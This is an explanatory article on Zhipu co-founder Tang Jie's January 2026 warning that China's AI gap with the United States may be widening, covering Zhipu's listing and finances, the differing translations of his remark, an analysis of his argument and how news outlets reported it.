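# Tang Jie's January 2026 warning that the AI gap between China and the United States may be widening

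## Tang Jie, Zhipu and the week of the Hong Kong listing

Tang Jie is a Chinese computer scientist, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a co-founder of Zhipu, which makes the GLM family of AI models. On 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong, he told an industry summit in Beijing that China's gap with the United States in AI might be widening. His warning contrasted with the prevailing mood, because Chinese models that anyone can download had gained users and prestige throughout 2025, and some of the best known were Zhipu's.

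The company does business as Z.ai outside China. It listed under the English name Knowledge Atlas Technology, which it changed to Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026). Filings and press reports therefore use several names for it.

### Open-weight, closed and unreleased models

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its developers run enormous amounts of text, with parts hidden, through a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. After each guess at a missing piece, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. GLM-130B, an early model from Tang's group, had 130 billion parameters and trained on more than a trillion tokens (words and word fragments), according to Tang's homepage. After this initial training, developers train a model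 further to follow instructions, reason in steps or work as an "agent" that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a long task.

The finished parameters are a very large file, and the maker decides who gets it. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Executives and journalists usually call this "open source", although the makers seldom publish the training data. The file for a closed model stays on the maker's servers, and customers send in text and receive answers through an app or a programming interface (API), usually for a fee. Outsiders can still test a closed model by asking it questions and scoring the answers, but they cannot test an unreleased model, which exists only inside a company. Staff may work with an unreleased model for months before the public sees it, and the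 company may decide never to release it.

The leading American models are mostly closed, while the best-known Chinese ones are mostly open-weight. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, says the open Qwen models from the e-commerce company Alibaba attract startups unwilling to pay OpenAI or Anthropic. But ByteDance, which owns TikTok and runs China's most popular chatbot, has largely kept its models closed. By April 2026, Alibaba and Zhipu had also released some of their newest models as closed models, at least at first.

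Zhipu gives models away but charges customers when it runs the models for them. Companies also release models for more modest reasons. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Qwen, told the January summit that his team had published a very small model in 2023 because a junior colleague pointed out that many students could not afford to experiment on anything larger. With the small model, the colleague said, they might graduate on time. Lin's account appears in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), an abridged English translation of the summit's transcript.

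### From a Tsinghua laboratory to GLM

Tang comes from a remote part of Sichuan, in western China. He received his doctorate in computer science from Tsinghua University in 2006 and joined the department the same year, according to the university. He specialised in data mining, the search for hidden patterns in large data sets. Before his work on language models, he was best known for AMiner, a search engine for research papers and the people who write them. Tang writes on his homepage that it includes over 200 million papers. The 2008 paper that introduced AMiner later won a Test-of-Time Award from SIGKDD, the main association of data-mining researchers.

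Tang ran marathons and triathlons, and a profile carried by the Greek news site To Vima suggests he managed his laboratory in the same spirit. Kevin Zhong, who worked there briefly as a master's student, recalled researchers staying until 3 a.m. to finish their tests. Yang Zhilin, another of Tang's students, later founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and is now one of Zhipu's chief rivals.

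In 2018 the Chinese government cleared the way for researchers at state universities and institutes to start companies. Tang spun Zhipu out of his laboratory a year later and funded it in part with a data-analytics platform whose clients included Google and IBM. The laboratory was well regarded internationally for its work on graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, two ways of handling data about how things are connected. Tang told the summit that the laboratory paused both in 2019 and moved everyone to large models. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Zhipu set out to build a model as good.

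GLM stands for General Language Model, a training method that Tang and his colleagues published in 2022. It removes stretches of text at random and trains the model to fill in the blanks. GLM-130B followed, then a chat version, ChatGLM. According to Tang's homepage, ChatGLM-6B, a small version that the group released openly, has been downloaded nearly ten million times. Tang had been releasing models openly for years before he spoke about the limits of doing so.

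Tang is Zhipu's chief scientist, and Liu Debing chairs the board. In a December 2025 filing, Knowledge Atlas Technology named nine directors and proposed directors, including Tang's co-founder Li Juanzi but not Tang.

### DeepSeek and the bet on coding

Zhipu's first attempt at a mass product, a chatbot launched in August or September 2023, disappointed the company. Tang described the launch during the summit's panel discussion, which appears in full in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). About a dozen other chatbots were already on the market by then, and none of them attracted as many users as expected. Tang concluded that chat alone did not solve real problems.

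In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng had founded less than two years earlier, released a powerful, cheap open-weight reasoning model. American share prices briefly fell, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model impressive. The release also put pressure on Chinese competitors. Investors rang Yang Zhilin at Moonshot, and one asked why he had not seen DeepSeek coming. Tang concluded from the release that the "chat wars" were over. After what he called intense internal debates, Zhipu focused on coding.

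Programming suits the current way of training models because a computer can check whether code runs and passes its tests. Zhipu later gave this as its reason for choosing programming in Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). On 28 July 2025 it released GLM-4.5, which combined reasoning, coding and agent work in one model. Tang told the summit that Zhipu led the Chinese field that day, in a contest where GLM, Qwen and Kimi kept overtaking one another. Users soon found that when they asked for a playable version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* in a single prompt, the model produced code full of bugs. Zhipu responded by collecting many real programming environments and letting the model practise in them, with a reward whenever its work passed the checks. This technique is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

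According to Xu in *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions*, the company charged 20 yuan (about US$3) a month for its coding assistant, a fraction of what Anthropic charged for its own.

By the end of 2025, Chinese models held nearly all of the top five places on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026), but the article itself also describes a strong year for Chinese developers, above all in open models. Their models had overtaken other open models, chiefly Meta's Llama, but this did not show how far they were from the closed American systems.

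### Revenue and losses

Zhipu's listing made its accounts public, which was rare for a company of this kind. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the brokerage uSMART's summary of the prospectus, and the later ones from the company's results.

| Period | Revenue (RMB million) | Net loss (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 143.7 |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 788.0 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,958.0 |
| 2025 | 724.3 | 4,718.2 |
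| First half of 2026 | 953.9 | 2,072.0 |

Revenue more than doubled every year up to 2025, and losses grew too. In 2025 the company took in about US$105 million and lost about US$680 million, roughly six and a half times its revenue. Research was the main expense, costing RMB3.18 billion that year, more than four times its revenue, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*.

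Investors who bought in January 2026 had seen accounts only up to June 2025, when Zhipu's business was rather different. Most of its revenue then came from installing models on customers' own machines, often for state bodies and large firms. The open platform, through which developers pay to use GLM over the internet, earned only RMB29 million in the first half of 2025. It earned RMB161 million in the second half, after the release of GLM-4.5, and RMB825 million in the first half of 2026, when it made up 86.5 per cent of revenue. On these figures, the bet on coding succeeded commercially, though mostly after the listing.

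Zhipu remained much smaller than its American competitors. By the middle of 2025 Tang had raised around US$1.25 billion from technology companies, venture capitalists and state-backed funds, while OpenAI and Anthropic were raising far more. In July 2026, according to the profile in To Vima, Zhipu had annual recurring revenue of US$1 billion and Anthropic had annual revenue of US$65 billion. Zhipu did find it easier to raise money later. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reports that it completed a round of about that size in September 2026. This was roughly nine times what it had raised in the January listing.

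### Thursday to Saturday

Zhipu's shares began trading on Thursday 8 January 2026. The company sold 37,419,500 shares at HK$116.20 each, a price that valued it at about HK$51 billion (US$6.55 billion), according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the underwriters. The sale raised HK$4.35 billion (US$558 million). Demand had exceeded supply, and the shares rose more than 12 per cent on the first day, to above HK$130. Zhipu planned to spend about 70 per cent of the net proceeds on research and development.

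Liu Debing, the chairman, presented Zhipu at the ceremony as a representative of China's whole large-model sector. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst quoted in eNCA's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI*, did not expect a profit "any time soon", as that would require much cheaper computing and much greater demand. Zhipu was also at a political disadvantage because the US government had put it on an export-control blacklist a year earlier.

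MiniMax followed on Friday 9 January. Founded in 2022, it makes tools that generate speech, music, video and text, and sells them mainly to consumers outside China. Its shares gained 80 per cent on their first day. Xu gives valuations of about US$14 billion for MiniMax and US$9 billion for Zhipu after the two debuts, against about US$500 billion for OpenAI and US$350 billion for Anthropic. Together, the two Chinese companies were worth less than three per cent of the combined value of the two American ones. Investors remained enthusiastic nonetheless, and by April Zhipu's shares stood more than 570 per cent above the offer price.

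The summit, called AGI-Next, took place on Saturday 10 January. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the hoped-for kind of AI that could match people at all kinds of mental work. Some reports date the summit to Monday 12 January, but that is when Caixin published its account, which places the event on Saturday.

Tang was a host as well as a speaker. ChinaTalk names Tsinghua and Zhipu as joint hosts, while Geopolitechs says the university's Beijing Key Laboratory for Foundation Models initiated the event. The Chinese technology blog that first released the transcript named Tang as the convener and praised his ability to bring people together. Most of the speakers worked for his competitors, which supports that praise.

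Tang, his former student Yang Zhilin and Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave keynotes. ChinaTalk lists a fourth keynote speaker, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently moved to Tencent, the owner of WeChat. Li Guangmi then moderated a panel with Tang, Lin, Yao (who joined remotely) and Yang Qiang, a professor known for federated learning, a way of training models on data that stays with its owners. Zhang Bo, a senior member of the Chinese scientific establishment, closed the day. DeepSeek sent nobody. The explanation in the transcript is "reasons everyone knows", which ChinaTalk's translators take to mean that the company was busy with a new model.

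Much of the discussion was about the move from chatbots to agents and which research idea would come next. Tang spoke about both in his keynote and again on the panel. In the keynote, he told an audience still enjoying a good year for Chinese open models that the gap between China and the United States might be growing.

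## What Tang Jie said and the argument behind it

Tang's remark about the United States took up four sentences in the second half of a long technical talk. He had already described how Zhipu trains models to write code and operate phones, and listed its open releases of 2025. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) includes more of the keynote than the ChinaTalk translation and shows what came just before the remark. Tang cited the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where almost all the "blue models" in the top five came from China. Blue apparently marked open models, since he took the ranking as a sign of China's influence in that field. He then asked whether developers could keep improving models by scaling, which means using more data, more computing power and larger models, and turned to the comparison with the United States.

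### The passage in the keynote

In ChinaTalk's translation, Tang began by saying that after the latest open releases, some people might feel excited and think that Chinese models had surpassed American ones. Someone can reject that belief without thinking the gap is widening, since China could be behind but catching up.

Tang said the real answer was "probably that our gap might still be widening". The only reason he gave in the passage was that American models were mostly still closed.

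In his next sentence, Tang said Chinese developers were "playing in open source to make ourselves feel good" and that the gap "hasn't narrowed the way we imagined". This was harsher in tone but a weaker claim than his previous sentence, which suggested that the gap might be growing. The new description would also fit a gap that had narrowed a little, but less than people hoped.

He finished by saying that China might be doing pretty well in some areas but had to acknowledge the challenges and gaps it faced. He did not name those areas or give any dates or measurements. He also did not mention money, chips or American export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He went straight on to what researchers should do next.

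### How the translations differ

Tang spoke Chinese, and the English versions of his remark come from different sources. ChinaTalk translated a transcript from the blog Cyber Zen Heart and cut the day's discussion to about half its length. Wallstreetcn's text comes from Quantum Bit, a Chinese technology outlet. The English is rough, and "HLE", which stands for Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, is written out as "Human-Level Evaluation". Geopolitechs translated the panel discussion and quoted one sentence of the keynote in its introduction. The news agency AFP, whose report appeared in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, quoted a few phrases. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) drew on reporting by the South China Morning Post (SCMP).

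| Version | Wording | Claim about the gap | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | "probably that our gap might still be widening" | Possibly growing | American models are mostly closed |
| The Standard (AFP) | "may actually be widening" | Possibly growing | American models are mostly closed |
| eWeek (SCMP) | "may in fact be widening" | Possibly growing | The US has many models that it has not released |
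| Wallstreetcn | "may not be narrowing and could even be widening" | Possibly not shrinking, perhaps growing | None |
| Geopolitechs | "may not have narrowed" | Possibly not shrinking | None |

All five versions qualify the remark with "may", "might" or "could". ChinaTalk's is the most tentative, with both "probably" and "might". Its "still" could mean that the gap had been growing for some time, whereas "actually" and "in fact" only contrast the remark with the optimism around it. Two more translations are close to AFP's. Egypt Independent has "may be widening", and MEXC's *Top China AI researchers say the tech gap with the U.S* (2026), a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's news page, has "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening".

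Geopolitechs' wording differs in substance, because a gap that has not narrowed may have stayed the same. Someone who read only that version would not learn that Tang thought the gap might be growing. Geopolitechs also translated other remarks more freely than ChinaTalk did, which is some reason to trust its version less. On the panel, for example, Tang predicted a major research breakthrough in 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, he hoped Zhipu would achieve it but admitted it might not. Geopolitechs' translation leaves out that admission and has him working hard to make sure Zhipu would lead.

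Caixin paraphrased the remark as a warning that China had not caught up with the best closed American models and risked falling further behind. This warning about the future is easier to defend than a claim that the gap was already growing in January 2026.

The versions also differ on Tang's reason, which affects the argument more than the choice between "may" and "might". In the SCMP wording that eWeek quotes, the gap may be widening because the United States has "many models that they have not released to the public". eWeek adds that, in Tang's view, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) measure only public systems, and American firms probably have more advanced ones internally. Neither ChinaTalk's nor Wallstreetcn's version of the keynote includes anything like this.

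The difference may have arisen in translation. A company that keeps a model closed has not released its parameters, and a reporter could easily shorten this to "has not released the model". Tang may also have said more than the published texts preserve, since ChinaTalk abridged its source and Quantum Bit edited its own. The two reasons still differ, because the public can use a closed model but not an unreleased one.

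### The argument step by step

Tang did not present his remark as a formal argument, but ChinaTalk's version suggests this reasoning:

1. People think that China has overtaken the United States because Chinese open models have done so well.
2. The leading American models are mostly closed.
3. A comparison of open models therefore leaves out most of the best American ones and flatters China.
4. So the gap may be widening.

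The claim about the source of the excitement is largely right, since the leaderboard result that Tang cited was a success among open models. But some of the optimism came from direct comparisons with closed models, and discounting the comparisons among open models does not rebut those. In his keynote that day, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said that the company's Kimi K2 model had scored 45 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, higher than OpenAI's score.

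Tang answered Yang's point elsewhere in his talk, although he did not connect the answer to the gap. In Wallstreetcn's text, he warned that many models do very well on individual benchmarks without giving users a better experience. For this reason, Zhipu also asked experienced engineers to judge its models on real programming tasks. Yao Shunyu of Tencent made a similar point on the panel. He said that Anthropic's Claude might not come first on programming leaderboards, but everyone knew it was one of the most usable models. If Chinese developers train their models for particular tests, the scores could overstate how good those models are, even in a comparison that includes every closed American model. This would be a better reason for caution than the one Tang gave, but it would still not show that the gap was growing.

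The leading American models were mostly closed, so a ranking of open models overstates China's position. Suppose the ten best models in the world are American and closed, and the eleventh is Chinese and open. The Chinese model ranks first among open models, however far it is behind the other ten. A Chinese developer could also rise from fifth to first in the open ranking because Meta had a bad year, without getting any closer to OpenAI or Anthropic.

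The argument's conclusion does not follow. Outsiders can test a closed model through its maker's service, so a researcher can put the same questions to a closed American model and an open Chinese one and compare the scores. This shows how well the closed model performs even though its maker keeps details such as the number of parameters, the training data and the methods secret.

Epoch AI, a research institute, compares models, including closed ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025), using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. By this measure, every model to set the top score since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These figures support Tang's point that China had not overtaken the United States. They also show that outsiders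 can measure the gap with closed models, so he could not infer that it was growing just because the American models were closed.

Tang's argument would hold if it drew a more modest conclusion, that leading among open models is not the same as leading overall. This fits his remark that the gap had not narrowed as people imagined, and it is enough to correct anyone who thought China had already won. But it does not show whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

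The comparison can instead include unreleased models, as the SCMP wording does. Outsiders cannot test these, so a company's internal models could be well ahead of its public ones without anyone outside knowing. But even a large hidden lead would not have to be growing. Suppose American companies use their best models internally for four months before releasing them, and Chinese companies need another seven months to release something as good. The Chinese public models are then 11 months behind the American internal ones. That lag grows only if American companies hold models back for longer or Chinese companies take longer to match what they release. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and if they hold theirs back for two months, the lag between the best internal models on each side is nine months.

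Tang's "because" could also mean that keeping models closed makes the gap grow. When Chinese companies publish their models and methods, American researchers can learn from them, but closed American companies publish much less. According to MEXC, some Western researchers have adopted techniques that DeepSeek published for making AI development more efficient. Differences in revenue could also widen the gap. AFP noted that free, open models attract users quickly but bring in less money than closed ones, and a company with less money can spend less on its next model.

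Tang did not spell out either mechanism, and Yao's remarks on the panel count somewhat against the one about methods. Yao said that once somebody has shown that something can be done, Chinese teams are confident they can work out how to do it within months. An American company shows this whenever it sells access to a new closed model, even if it publishes nothing about its methods. If Yao is right, secrecy would delay Chinese companies but would not necessarily make them fall further behind each year.

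### The research agenda for 2026

After his remark about the gap, Tang asked what large models still lacked compared with people. His answers amount to a research programme, much of it on problems that nobody in the United States had solved either.

Tang began with multimodal models, which handle images, sound and other kinds of input as well as text. He compared the aim to "sensory integration", the way the brain combines sight, hearing and touch into one impression. He admitted that these models, including Zhipu's, had not drawn much attention, because most companies were working on text. He made them a priority for 2026 because he thought AI would need this ability to complete long tasks on phones and computers, and later to work in the physical world.

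Tang then turned to memory and continual learning. Language models normally stop learning when their training ends, but continual learning would let them keep absorbing knowledge as they work. He wanted models to have four levels of memory: a person's short-term, working and long-term memory, and the knowledge that humanity writes down. He said his own knowledge might be lost within a hundred years if nobody recorded it somewhere like Wikipedia.

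He also hoped for models that could reflect on their own behaviour and explain it. He thought models already had some ability to reflect, but that self-awareness was much harder. Experts disagreed about whether it was possible, and Tang was "somewhat supportive" of trying.

In a more immediately practical part of the programme, Tang wanted new designs that could handle very long texts and store knowledge more compactly. The Transformer, the network design behind most large language models, compares each piece of a text with the other pieces, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation. Moonshot was working on the same problem. Yang Zhilin said that its experimental Kimi Linear design, whose computation grows only in proportion to length, ran six to ten times faster on very long texts and performed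 better than the standard method.

Tang called scaling a lazy approach in Wallstreetcn's version of the talk, though he did not intend to give it up. He distinguished scaling known methods, with more data and computing power, from searching for new ones. One of his concerns was that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the technique Zhipu used to improve its coding models, was running out of tasks that a computer can check. People still have to judge whether a web page looks good, for example. Tang wanted models that could eventually set their own tasks and define their own rewards.

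This agenda was a response to a weakness that Yao described on the panel. He said Chinese researchers preferred safe problems, and the risky ones he gave as examples, long-term memory and continual learning, were both on Tang's list. But Americans were paying attention to these problems too. Yao reported that people in every café in Silicon Valley were talking about models that learn by themselves, and when the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change, he named OpenAI. Tang's agenda gave Chinese companies a way to compete on new ideas, but no obvious head start.

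Tang was nevertheless "very confident" that 2026 would bring major innovations of this kind. One reason was that universities had begun to catch up with industry. He said that a few years earlier, companies had ten thousand GPUs (the chips that train AI models) while a university had one or none. The difference had since shrunk to perhaps tenfold, so he expected professors to contribute new ideas. He may be right, but he said that professors in Silicon Valley were also taking up such work, so this does not suggest that China in particular would benefit. His other reason was that scaling had become an inefficient way to improve models.

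### Intelligence efficiency

On the panel, Tang proposed that researchers measure what he called "intelligence efficiency", the gain in a model's intelligence per unit of investment:

intelligence efficiency = gain in intelligence ÷ additional investment

He explained the idea with training data. Developers had increased it from about 10 terabytes to 30, he said, and might go to 100, but they had to ask how much the model would improve and what the computation would cost. A company could spend "one or two billion" and get very little. ChinaTalk gives no currency for this sum, while Geopolitechs gives it in dollars. Tang thought reinforcement learning was also yielding less than it had at first.

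Efficiency can fall while models keep improving. Suppose a model improves by the same amount each time its developers triple the training data. Going from 10 to 30 terabytes takes 20 more terabytes, and going from 30 to 90 takes 60 more, so the second step brings only a third as much improvement per additional terabyte. Scaling still raises the upper limit of intelligence, as Tang acknowledged, but each improvement takes more resources than the one before.

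Geopolitechs puts this idea next to the gap remark in its introduction, although Tang raised them in separate parts of the day. They are related in one respect, since a company with a tenth of another's budget must be ten times as efficient to make the same gain. When returns fall, the richer company gets less for its extra money, so a cheaper method can matter more than a larger budget. Tang said innovation tends to come when investment is massive and efficiency has become the bottleneck.

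Tang did not define intelligence efficiency precisely enough for it to be measured. He gave no unit for intelligence, did not say whether investment meant money, data or computing power, and offered no figures for any Chinese or American model. Yang Zhilin's keynote used a related but more exact idea, "token efficiency", which is how much a model learns from a given amount of text. Moonshot had switched to Muon, a different procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, which Yang said reached the same prediction error with half as much data. He argued that when good data is scarce, this saving also makes a better model possible, because developers can still use all the data they have and the model learns twice as much from it.

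Greater efficiency would help China close the gap only if Chinese companies gained more from it than American ones. Chinese developers have published many of their efficient methods, and an American company that adopts one can apply it with a larger budget.

Tang's fellow panellists were also less sure that the returns were falling. According to Geopolitechs' transcript, Lin Junyang thought reinforcement learning was still at an early stage because nobody had yet applied computing power to it at full scale. Yao said AI for businesses was improving with no sign of slowing, mainly because companies kept making models larger and training them on real tasks. If Lin and Yao were right, more money and computing power would keep producing better models, and the richer companies would keep their advantage for longer than Tang hoped.

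### A gap in research

At the end of the panel, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that in three to five years the world's leading AI company would be Chinese. Yao thought the probability was quite high. Lin put it at 20 per cent when Li pressed him for a number. He called that "very optimistic", partly because American companies had far more computing power for research. Yang Qiang expected China to do well in consumer products, as it had with the internet. Tang spoke last and gave no probability, and Li did not press him for one.

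Tang began his answer by conceding that there was "indeed a gap in research" between China and the United States, especially in companies' AI laboratories. Geopolitechs' version has "foundational research" instead and leaves out the companies. In both versions he acknowledged the gap without the hedges he used in the keynote, but he did not say that it was growing.

The concession supports his warning better than closedness does. If American companies do more original research, they are more likely to find the next important method, and Chinese companies will then have to catch up again. That would be a reason to expect the gap to widen at times, particularly after a breakthrough, and it fits Caixin's reading of the keynote as a warning about the future. But Yao's account of how quickly Chinese teams reproduce a proven method suggests that the gap could close within months. For the gap to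 stay wider, American companies would have to make discoveries faster than Chinese companies could copy them.

Tang then said he was hopeful because researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s were far better than earlier generations. He joked that his own generation was the unluckiest, because the older professors were still working and the world had already passed to the younger ones. He also said China now had clever people who dared to take serious risks, such as Lin, Yao and the Kimi team. Yao had just said that China might still lack enough people of this kind. Tang's examples were fellow speakers at his own summit, so they do little to show how many others there were.

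Tang also thought conditions were improving and that the government could help. Lin had complained that delivering products to customers used up most of his team's computing power, and Tang wanted people like Lin to have more time for real innovation. He mentioned competition between large and small companies, the difficulties startups face and the general business environment, but did not propose a particular policy.

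He said the rest depended on the researchers, who would have to take risks and keep going even though conditions would never be perfect. If they persisted, he said, "maybe the ones who make it to the end will be us".

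## How the press reported the warning

English-language reports appeared within a day of the summit but gave opposite accounts of the same panel. Liu and Huang's Bloomberg article, *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*, began with prominent Chinese developers warning that their country was unlikely to overtake the United States soon. The Reuters report, carried by the Bahraini news site GDN Online, began with leading researchers' view that China could narrow the gap by taking more risks. It left out Tang's warning and quoted him only on risk-taking and on his hope that the government would give bold young researchers more time to innovate.

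### Bloomberg, Semafor and the South China Morning Post

Bloomberg's headline ended with "After $1B IPO Week", a reference to the roughly US$1.2 billion that Zhipu and MiniMax had just raised between them. This created a contrast between investors, who were backing Chinese developers, and the founder of one newly listed company, who doubted that China was catching up. The headline attributed the warning to "leaders", but the remark about a widening gap was Tang's. Lin Junyang of Alibaba and Yao Shunyu of Tencent had answered a different question, about whether a Chinese company could lead the world in three to five years.

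Business Today's *'Stretched thin'* (2026), an Indian summary of the Bloomberg story, quotes Lin at length on computing power. It does not name Tang and reports only that people at Tencent and Zhipu shared Lin's view of the gap. But Yao of Tencent had told the panel that a Chinese company had quite a high chance of leading.

Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) also treated the three companies as agreeing. It named Zhipu but not Tang, and its headline left out his "might". Semafor attributed the warning to a lack of resources and American export controls, and did not mention closed models.

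The South China Morning Post put Lin's estimate of less than 20 per cent in its headline. The article's opening, which appears in OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US*, presented the speakers' comments as a sign of the gap in chips and chipmaking equipment. But the newspaper also included one of Tang's reasons for his warning, that concerning unreleased American models. When eWeek retold the story, it attributed the estimate to researchers from several companies, although Lin was the only panellist who gave a number.

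That number is 20 per cent in both English transcripts but "less than 20" in the news reports. The reporters may be right, since CNN later quoted Lin as saying "below 20 percent".

### Caixin, AFP and CNN

Caixin gave the gap less prominence. Its story was mainly about the limits of chatbots and the move to agents, and Tang's warning came in the middle, after a paragraph on what Zhipu had been building. Like Tang, Caixin compared China with the best closed American models. It did not mention chips or export controls. The closest it came was a remark by Yang Zhilin of Moonshot that improving AI takes more than computing power.

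AFP's report in The Standard came closer to Tang's reasoning than the other news agency reports. It quoted his remark that American models are mostly closed, followed by an ellipsis and his call to acknowledge China's challenges. The ellipsis replaced his harshest line, about Chinese developers playing in open source to make themselves feel good. Just before the quotation, AFP explained that open models earn less than closed ones, so readers could easily have concluded that Tang was worried about revenue. AFP treated export controls as a separate problem and relied on outside analysts to explain it.

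CNN returned to the subject a few weeks later in John Liu's analysis, *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Liu quoted Tang's warning but not his reason for it, and wrote that some developers thought China "may have fallen further behind". For an explanation, he cited experts who blamed restricted access to chips and a shortage of capital. Later in the article, he noted that closed American models still led on overall performance even though Chinese models dominated among open ones. Tang had made much the same point, but Liu did not connect it to him.

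### The Decoder's sentence

The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, published *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, a report of four short paragraphs. It relayed Tang's warning that the gap might be widening, then added, "though recent open-source releases suggest otherwise". Tang had said that these releases were misleading people, because the leading American models were closed. The report cited the releases as evidence against him and did not mention closed models. Its readers could reasonably have thought that Tang had overlooked China's recent successes.

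The added clause could be a fair objection. If each new Chinese open model comes closer to the best closed American model than the last one did, the gap is narrowing, even though only one side publishes its models. The Decoder had some grounds for thinking this was happening. Its *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which apparently appeared shortly before the summit, summarised a Stanford University analysis that put the best Chinese open models only slightly behind leading closed systems. A caption went further and described the Chinese models as having "caught up", but the article also gave Epoch AI's average lag of seven months, which does not fit the caption.

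MEXC cited a more recent figure from Epoch AI, which put models from DeepSeek and Alibaba only four months behind. Reporters could have used this figure to challenge Tang properly, because it compares Chinese models with the best American ones and shows a change over time.

The Decoder named no release and gave no score, so it more probably lost Tang's reasoning while condensing other outlets' stories. An earlier copy of the page lists Bloomberg and Reuters as sources, but no transcript. Since the Reuters text omits the warning, the sentence about Tang probably came from Bloomberg. AFP's wording suggests how the mistake could have happened. AFP faithfully summarized Tang as saying that the gap might be widening "despite the achievements" of Chinese companies in open models. Rewriting "despite" as "though these suggest otherwise" turns a success that Tang had acknowledged into evidence that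 he was wrong.

The Decoder made a clearer error about Yao. It reported that he had cited three to five years as a realistic time for China to catch up, but the moderator, Li Guangmi, had set that period in his question, and Yao did not predict when anything would happen. Yao was also talking about China taking the lead, not just catching up. Reuters had reported his answer correctly, so The Decoder seems to have introduced the mistake.

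The Decoder also repeated Reuters's point that a lack of advanced chipmaking machines was the main technical hurdle. This reasonably summarizes what Yao said about technology, although he also named the software ecosystem. But The Decoder left out his view that a shortage of people willing to make very risky bets mattered more.

The Decoder stated as fact, without attribution, that American computing infrastructure is one to two orders of magnitude (10 to 100 times) larger than China's. The figure was Lin's estimate, and in ChinaTalk's translation he said that American infrastructure "may" be that much larger.

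The Decoder also reported that executives at the conference had cited export controls. In the panel transcript published by Geopolitechs, Yao discusses chipmaking machines and Lin discusses computing power, but nobody mentions export controls. The controls are clearly relevant because they stop China from buying the best chips and machines, but reporters may have supplied the explanation that The Decoder and Semafor attributed to the speakers.

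### How the chip shortage became Tang's argument

Most of the reports included the chip shortage, but only a few kept Tang's own reason for the warning.

| Report | Tang's reason | Role of chips and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Caixin | Compares China with closed American models | None |
| The Standard (AFP) | American models are mostly closed | A separate obstacle |
| eWeek (South China Morning Post) | The US has unreleased models | The main cause of the gap |
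| Semafor | Omitted | The reason for the speakers' warning |
| The Decoder | Omitted | "Key hurdles" |
| Liu (CNN) | Omitted | The main cause of the gap, with capital |
| MEXC (Wall Street Journal) | Omitted | The reason for the speakers' warning |

eWeek kept Tang's reason but mixed it with Lin's, describing the unreleased American systems as "supported by far greater compute and capital". The addition is plausible, but in the transcripts it was Lin who compared the two countries' computing power.

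Articles based on a Wall Street Journal story combined the arguments more thoroughly. MEXC opened with "the problem comes down to computer chips" and then went straight to Tang's warning. GovConWire, an American trade publication, quoted the warning directly after a sentence about export controls. Neither said outright that Tang was talking about chips, but most readers would have assumed it from the order. The Lowdown Blog's *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips* (2026) put two people's words inside one pair of quotation marks: "The primary bottleneck is chip-manufacturing capacity. The gap is actually widening." The first sentence is Yao's and the second is Tang's, shortened and without his "may be", but the blog attributed neither.

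It was the moderator, Li, who connected a widening gap with computing power at the summit. In Geopolitechs' transcript, Li asked Lin whether he was afraid of the "widening compute gap". Lin replied that nobody in the field could allow themselves to be afraid, and that he did not mind if his models were not the best in the world as long as they were useful.

The reporters may have accidentally improved Tang's case, since a large difference in computing power is a better reason to expect the gap to grow than American companies keeping their models closed. But the combined version misrepresents his priorities. A reader of MEXC would have thought that Tang mainly wanted more chips, when his main hope was for more efficient methods.

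### Lobbying, candour and other motives

Semafor also cited an unnamed analyst who thought the speakers had been so gloomy because they were trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Washington had agreed to the sales in December, but the Chinese government wanted companies to use domestic chips and had not yet given its approval. If company leaders told a prominent audience that they were falling behind, officials might worry more about the consequences of refusing.

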